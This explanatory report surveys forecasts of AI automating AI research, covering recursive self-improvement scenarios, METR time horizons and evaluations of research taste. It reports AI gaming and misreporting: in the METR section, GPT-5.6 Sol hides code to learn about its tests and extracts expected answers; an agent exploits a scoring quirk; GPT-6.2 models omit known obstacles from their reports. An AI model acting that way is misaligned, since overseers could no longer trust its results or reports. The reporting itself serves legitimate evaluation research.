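# How far AI will take over engineering and AI research: the competing forecasts and their likelihood

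## What does it mean for AI to take over AI research, and which futures are forecast?

AI research and development is the work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, improving hardware and building tools for AI models to use, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. Now AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and run a growing share of the experiments, and each new model helps to build the next. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will level off below the best human engineers and researchers, do most of the work while people direct it, or eventually design its own successors without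 human direction.

In a 1965 essay, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea's later development. In his writing from 2001 on, Eliezer Yudkowsky limited recursive self-improvement to changes that increase a system's ability to improve, rather than its score on some task. Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea mathematically with his Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change helps.

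Companies are now working towards something that looks more like a research department filling up with AI agents than a program editing itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through agents, people, automated tests and computers together, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer remarks that all this was abstract and futuristic until recently. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he attributes the change to current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research, and to their ability to work coherently over long periods.

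### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and making one takes many months. A team starts from its last model and a long list of possible changes, such as a different mix of training data, a modified network design or a new way of rewarding good answers. The team cannot try them all at full size because a single training run can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and choose the changes they expect to work at full size.

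The model then goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. This requires a large cluster of chips, which people have to keep running. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, many with answers a program can check, and a training algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Staff test the result, the company releases it or uses it internally, and what they learn shapes the next list of changes.

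These stages overlap in practice. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, considered sorting the work by stage but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur in every stage. It instead organized the work around the research cycle, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories. Many of the tasks are not coding, such as monitoring training runs to catch problems as they emerge, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the finished model available to users.

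The whole process involves both engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means choosing which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. This division comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Toner and colleagues draw nearly the same line between research engineers and research scientists, though they add that the two jobs overlap. If the error rate in a training run jumps in week five, for example, getting the run going again is engineering, while deciding whether the jump means that the new recipe is not worth pursuing is research.

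For forecasting, the distinction between choosing goals and carrying out the work matters more than the one between engineering and research, and it applies to both. As Anthropic describes its staff gaining responsibility, a newcomer fixes an export button that someone else has reported broken, a more experienced colleague finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The company says Claude can work out its own method for solving an underspecified problem but is still much worse than people at choosing the goal, in engineering as much as in research. Researchers call much of what is missing "research taste", the skill of knowing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and which results to trust. An AI system could take over nearly all the coding, debugging and monitoring without this skill.

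### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. They write that which one occurs depends on whether the trend in capabilities continues and, if it does, on what people choose to do.

In a stall, capability growth flattens and AI stays below the best human engineers and researchers in what matters most. Curves that look exponential often turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, and Anthropic gives several reasons why this one might. More data and computing power might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design that current frontier models share. Chip factories, power grids and the connections between chips could also limit growth, and a sudden loss of chips or electricity would cause a stall too. Anthropic thinks that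 even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000 as businesses adopt the AI that already exists.

Under human-steered acceleration, AI does most of the development work, while people still set research directions and judge results. This doesn't require a breakthrough in AI's research taste. If Claude handles everything except these decisions, each researcher can direct far more work than before, and each better model does a larger share of it. Anthropic imagines 100-person companies doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. But as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now come up with more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

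Computer scientists know this brake as Amdahl's law. Speed up one part of a process, and the parts left alone come to dominate the total time. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI made 80% of the work on a model ten times faster and people did the remaining 20% at their usual speed, a project that used to take 100 days would take 8 + 20 = 28 days, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, limiting the speedup to a factor of 5. Extending AI to 95% of the work would help more, giving a factor of about 6.9 at the same tenfold speed.

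One of Anthropic's larger figures has 100 people doing the work of 10,000. By the same formula, this requires the human effort per unit of output to fall to one percent of what it was. For that to happen, either almost no work can remain that only people can do, or people must become much faster at that work too.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors without meaningful human input. Anthropic thinks this is plausible if the technical trends continue and AI also acquires the ingenuity behind transformative human ideas. Progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast the systems found better ways to use it. People would shift towards overseeing and checking the output of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

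Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Today, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

This is the future that writers most often connect with an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as AI-driven progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less. Full automation may or may not set one off, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Companies might also hold back. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that whether to proceed should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

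Anthropic ranks the three futures without putting probabilities on them. It includes the stall "for completeness" and does not think it likely. It thinks the evidence points to human-steered acceleration, and it considers recursive self-improvement plausible. By the autumn the company's tone was more urgent. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI system can create its successor so far, but that one might do so before long. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this line in a sceptical commentary on the company's motives.

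Anthropic's main argument against a stall is that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not flattened yet. This is decent evidence about the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about where the curve ends, since an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to flatten. The ranking also deserves some caution because Anthropic sells the models whose progress it is forecasting and is the only source for much of the internal data.

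The ranking also leaves out timing. Human-steered acceleration could be permanent, or it could last a few years before AI systems take over directing the research. Expecting people to be in charge of research in 2027 and AI to be designing its successors by 2031 therefore does not contradict Anthropic.

### Automation, uplift and acceleration

People who argue about these futures often cite numbers that measure different things. For example, "AI does 80% of the work", "AI makes our researchers four times as productive" and "AI progress has doubled in speed" are separate claims, though they can sound alike, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

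The share of tasks automated describes who does the work, and it depends heavily on what one counts. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026 and, by August, completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The second figure is so much lower partly because writing code is only one part of research and development. Epoch AI tries to be more careful by rating every task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective.

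Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was about 4, which the company suspects was somewhat too high. In a survey on the use of AI tools, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, separated uplift in speed from uplift in value, meaning what a worker, a team or its leadership would find valuable. The two can differ greatly. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so the gain in value must be smaller than the gain in speed.

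Counting lines of code avoids the problem of self-reports, but it can overstate the increase in research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, warns that this does not amount to eight times the research. Using standard economic models and assuming that the code is as good as before, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone give an uplift of more than 2.

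Acceleration measures how many times faster AI capability grows now than in some earlier period. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on a version of this measure, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on models it expects to build, not on those it had already observed.

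METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that same month, showed a large gap between uplift and acceleration. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reported both figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

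Amdahl's law can reconcile the two figures. As an illustration, if the twelvefold gain applied to only half of what determines the pace of progress, overall progress would be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. The staff figure comes from informal polls and interviews and describes the newest model, while the index figure covers a year in which people mostly used weaker ones.

Progress can also speed up substantially before full automation, while people still do important parts of the work. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for this possibility.

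### Time horizon and capabilities index

To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale for capability, and forecasters mostly rely on two.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, which developed the measure, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to how the success rate falls as tasks get longer and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The doubling time has dropped from about seven months to about four, so the growth rate is roughly 1.75 times what it was.

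A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish them in far less time. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model of spring 2026, at a minimum of 16 hours, which is near the top of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Epoch AI has a more basic worry about what those tasks leave out. Fine-tuning a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

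A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It is needed because models quickly come to score too high on any single test for it to show which model is better. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. An index uses one table of results to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so newer, harder tests can extend the scale as models approach perfect scores on older ones. Epoch AI publishes such an index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, which is the source of the 1.9 figure.

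The points on an index have no natural unit, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable in any useful sense. Forecasters look instead at how fast scores rise. But the claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed still assumes that a point gained at the top of the scale means about as much as one gained lower down.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

Anthropic's three futures are one scheme among several. In September 2026, researchers in China posted a preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, that sorts systems into five levels of self-improvement. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, humans remain largely responsible for development at the lower levels, and the systems take on more of it at higher levels. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the scale as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. The levels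 help classify systems in the wide range between a coding assistant and an AI that builds its successor, but a system's level does not by itself determine how fast progress will go.

The same paper notes that engineers now also use "recursive self-improvement" for a more modest loop in which an agent improves its prompts, tools or memory while the underlying model stays unchanged. An announcement that a system has achieved recursive self-improvement may therefore refer only to this kind of loop.

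The CSET workshop's scheme is harder to line up with Anthropic's. Toner and colleagues found that participants kept talking past one another because they pictured the process of automation differently, and the report describes four of these pictures. In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing fraction of the work, and the productivity boost climbs from about 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond as each bottleneck is removed. In the "fizzle" picture, automation spreads just as it does in an explosion, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. In the "Amdahl's law" picture, some activities are never automated, and they hold progress to a manageable pace. In the "expanding pie" picture, people repeatedly discover that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people stay central even if progress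 is very fast.

These pictures separate two questions that Anthropic's essay mostly treats together: how much of the research AI does, and how fast AI improves. In a fizzle, AI could do nearly all the research and still make little progress, which fits none of Anthropic's three futures well. Human-steered acceleration, one of those futures, covers both the slow progress of the Amdahl's law picture and the possibly very fast progress of the expanding pie.

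The workshop predates most of the 2026 evidence, but its least comfortable finding still applies. Participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. When the sceptics pointed out that models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the optimists could answer that better software tools would soon fix this. The sceptics could dismiss the growing list of tasks that AI had taken over as unusually easy to describe and grade, and argue that fast progress through them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner.

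## How do AI systems compare with top engineers on well-specified work?

Most of the good measurements of AI against engineers come from tasks with a goal and a scoring rule fixed in advance, because evaluators can give the same task to many models and grade the results automatically. AI systems now finish many such tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they beat people by a wide margin at some kinds of optimization. These results give some support to the sceptics at the CSET workshop about which tasks AI takes over first. Evaluators seldom test the very best engineers, so it is harder to say how AI compares with them.

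### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length based on how long the task takes people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours make it a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed when checking the task.

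An agent then makes six separate attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If H is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success declines, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

When t equals H, this comes to one half. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. With b = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80% and about a seven-minute horizon at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the higher success rates matter more to an engineer deciding whether to leave a job unsupervised.

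A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who knew which tasks it could do reliably could get much more out of the model than its average success rate suggests.

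METR's time horizon series begins at two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research. The horizon passed two hours with GPT-5 in August 2025. It grew at least 240-fold in a little more than two years, from four minutes for Claude Opus 3 to "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's changes to its test explain little of the rise. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

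This comparison is with competent newcomers, whom METR likens to a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need in their own job. A "16-hour task" is therefore one that a capable person new to the code can do in two working days, though the engineer who wrote the code might finish it in an afternoon.

### Why the scale fails at the top

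When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on only a few long ones, so a handful of results can change it substantially.

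Cheating made this much worse when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

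| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the longest tasks. Counting those attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The wording of its prompts and task instructions may have affected how often the model cheated.

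METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because METR partly relied on the trend, its conclusion isn't fresh evidence that the trend continued. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

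Older coding benchmarks have a simpler version of the same problem. On CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Models have also saturated SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software bugs. Scores often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no correct solution, so a difference of a few points near the top may not reflect a difference in skill.

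### Races against the clock

Measuring how much faster an AI can make a program run avoids this ceiling because the score has no fixed maximum. At each model release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

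Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A program that runs 52 times as fast needs less than 2% of the original time, so more than 98% of the starting code's running time was avoidable. Code that a company's best engineers have spent months tuning is unlikely to leave nearly as much room for improvement.

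Anthropic thinks the comparisons on this one task are more informative than the size of the speed-up. Claude's improvement is striking, from slightly below the human mark to far above it in under a year. But the human mark reflects at most one working day of work. Anthropic doesn't say what an outstanding engineer would achieve in a month, or how long Claude worked.

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a tougher comparison. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as efficiently as possible, and the record draws on tricks that many contestants have found over time. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 AI models on a version about the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Across 153 autonomous runs, Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting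 point and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%.

Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after 24 hours and took almost nine days to reach its final result. Opus 5 closed about 35% in its first day and stopped after less than three days, so some of the difference between them may come from running time rather than ability. No GPT-6 model took part.

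These results compare AI with different human standards, so they don't necessarily conflict. Claude can far outdo what a skilled person achieves in a working day on code with plenty of room for improvement. In an equally well-defined contest, the best model in the field still falls short of what a community of enthusiasts has achieved. Forecasts about matching top engineers depend on how AI compares with the best work people have done, not with a skilled person's typical work.

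OpenAI now uses a NanoGPT test of its own in deciding how dangerous a model's research abilities are. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. In his newsletter thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the five tests of AI self-improvement behind the company's decision to rate Astra, but not Sol, as "High" in this category:

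- In a debugging test, the model gets the code and logs of research experiments that failed at OpenAI and has to identify the cause.
- In a test of kernels, small programs that perform one calculation on a chip, it has to beat the speed of a reference version while producing the same output.
- In the NanoGPT test, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- A test of post-training gives it a fixed budget of time and computing power to improve an existing language model at a specified task.
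- In a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI ranks its predictions on unseen data against reference solutions.

Mowshowitz calls Astra's NanoGPT result "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful at a task. He considers the five tests good enough when combined with the experience of people who use the model at OpenAI, though he doesn't think the tests give a great picture by themselves.

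The debugging test is the closest to a researcher's ordinary work because its failures really happened, but the graders already know what caused each one. A researcher whose experiment fails can't be sure whether there is a bug to find or the idea was bad. The other four tests all give the model a number to improve, and having one greatly affects how large a job AI can handle.

### Very large jobs with cheap checks

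Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks AI can do software jobs far larger than any in METR's collection if the work is easy and cheap to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimates that as of 1 March, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such jobs when they require few new ideas. The estimate assumes that the AI can spend about as much as a person would cost for the same work. The horizon would be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be only about 4 times as long.

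Greenblatt expected time horizons to be much shorter at higher reliability. For the end of 2026, he expected a 50% horizon of years to decades but thought the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days.

The AI writes a set of tests for the program it has to build, then keeps changing the program and rerunning the tests. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because the tests expose it. Several agents can write tests independently so that one faulty set does less damage. Easy checking also helps during training, since automatic checks can supply the reward. Greenblatt thinks a model gains more from being able to check its own work than from its developer being able to check it during training.

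Greenblatt adds that horizons on these jobs could grow faster than exponentially. If a system can notice and repair nearly all its own mistakes, there's no length at which it has to fail, so at some point each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the one before. He believes this has already begun for easily checked software. On METR's own tasks, however, steady exponential growth fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up towards infinity. Those models were older and the tasks were different, so both could be right.

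Part of his evidence is a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He also ran two projects that he thinks would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents then did what he judges to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs equals or beats a fairly complex commercial product in some respects, but it has bugs and lacks some features.

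The agents also set poor priorities, tended to declare the work finished too early and wrote low-quality code. Greenblatt had to remind them to keep going. He has not disclosed what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimate of how much work the agents did. He is also uncertain about the estimate, as his wide ranges show.

The same setup did far worse on an AI research task where the starting point was already well optimized. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that its progress equaled between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. The agents mostly tried small adjustments, spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish, and were not very good at finding ideas or choosing between them. An agent can learn from tests that its latest change failed, but not what to try next.

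### How far the results carry over

Little of the work at an AI company is as easy to check as Greenblatt's software projects. He thinks the work that is includes writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment, building well-defined internal tools and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Many improvements to a full-scale training run don't qualify, because testing them takes an expensive experiment. Greenblatt estimates that the models' time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half of their horizon on METR's tasks. Combined with his factor of 20, this implies that the same models could handle easily checked jobs 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary company tasks they can handle.

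METR also found in its original research that agents did worse on messier tasks. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

Code may pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or make the next change more difficult. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench, mainly for reasons like these. The gap between AI and human code quality may be closing. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though they don't all agree.

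Claude also finds mistakes that these engineers miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. Anthropic considers the engineers who wrote the code among the best in the world at building such systems, so this is one of the few direct comparisons with top people. It is incomplete because the company doesn't report how many false alarms the review would have raised.

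On messy work, people also rely more on an AI system's own reports. If an agent leaves a problem out of its report on an easily checked task, a failed test will probably reveal it. Without such a test, the problem may go unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. In METR's experience, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways around tests that professionals had designed to be hard to fool, so a busy engineer's improvised checks won't always stop a model from doing the same.

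The most encouraging figures for real work come from Anthropic, which sorts its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another on the live system, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. It took about two hours to do what would normally have taken a person two to three days.

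A Claude model counted a session as a success if Claude Code had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. A judge from the same family of models may have some of the same blind spots, and a user who overlooks an error won't correct it. Anthropic's employees also choose what to give Claude, and presumably learn over time which jobs suit it. So the 76% is Claude's success rate on the open-ended problems they brought to it, with an engineer present to steer. It doesn't measure how often Claude would succeed alone at the company's hardest problems.

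OpenAI's figures for agents working on their own are much lower. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. That last task is programming, which is supposedly AI's strongest subject. Agents may do poorly at it partly because such code has to work quickly and reliably inside a large system, which is much harder to check than whether a small program gives the right output.

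Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's numbers, with each task at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are crude because they rest on two data points for each month. Both are far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the gap is larger than Greenblatt's factor of 2 or 3 would suggest. Some of the gap may arise because the two organizations base their task times on different people. OpenAI's hours presumably refer to researchers who know the company's systems, and a job that takes them three hours could take one of METR's newcomers several times as long.

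On this estimate, the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks doubled surprisingly fast, about every five months, which is not much slower than the roughly four months on METR's clean tasks. Greenblatt saw no sign in the spring that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work was growing quickly. If both are right, results on well-specified tasks exaggerate what AI can do at an AI company today but are a fair guide to how fast it is improving there. An AI that matched people on tasks of a few hours would still leave most of a research project to them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an evaluation that Epoch AI published.

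## Can AI systems choose research questions and judge results?

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor, requires research taste. The system has to choose the questions itself and recognize when an answer is good enough to build on. If AI systems can run any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth running, people have to keep directing the work, however fast it goes.

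Evaluators can test how well a model designs experiments and interprets results by giving it a fixed problem and scoring what it achieves, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) do in *TasteVal*. Testing how well a model picks problems is much harder, since it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. Most of the evidence therefore concerns problems that people chose, and AI systems are catching up with experts on these very quickly. The systems have done much worse in the few tests that let them make more of the decisions.

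### Choosing between two options

The simplest test of judgment is to ask a model which of two options is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only the preferences they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 60% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

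Models' preferences can also be unstable. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering decisions, asking each question twice with the options in opposite orders. Swapping the options changed many models' answers, so a model got credit for a question only if it was right both times.

Jaffe and Sherburn object that a test like TASTE compares a model's choices with those of experts, who may be wrong about how the research would turn out. Anthropic got closer to real outcomes by reviewing its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the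 better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments where the researcher had gone astray. A model that is just as good as the researcher, but makes its mistakes at different times, would usually win at those moments and lose at moments picked because the researcher did well. Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

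How models compare with researchers in ordinary work depends on how often researchers take detours, so neither percentage measures it alone. If every moment belonged to one of these two groups, models with these success rates would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of the moments were detours, which seems like a lot for good researchers. But the calculation somewhat understates the models' performance, because a model that suggested the same strong move as the researcher presumably didn't count as better.

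The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. But it is modest relative to the uncertainty in each figure, about eight points either way.

### The weak-to-strong project

Running a research project is harder than commenting on someone else's experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of agents investigate how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The question matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are.

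The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A small model, the teacher, supplied unreliable labels, and the agents had to find a way of training a larger model, the student, without seeing the correct ones. Their score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap.

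Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues had expected some of the agents' methods to fail.

The contest favored the agents. Two people working ordinary days for a week put in roughly 100 hours, and they were adapting known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code and could try anything. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see each score, which rewards persistence and makes it easier to exploit quirks of the test. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could score well while ignoring the teacher. Wen and colleagues ran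 their main comparison on the chat data because it was harder to cheat on.

People also made most of the choices that call for taste. They picked the problem, built the scoring, and gave each of the nine agents a different research direction. When Wen and colleagues left out the directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. This is fairly direct evidence that the agents were bad at diversifying their approaches on their own, though a short list of starting points was enough to fix the problem.

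The winning methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects it hadn't adapted the method well enough, rather than that the method is fundamentally flawed.

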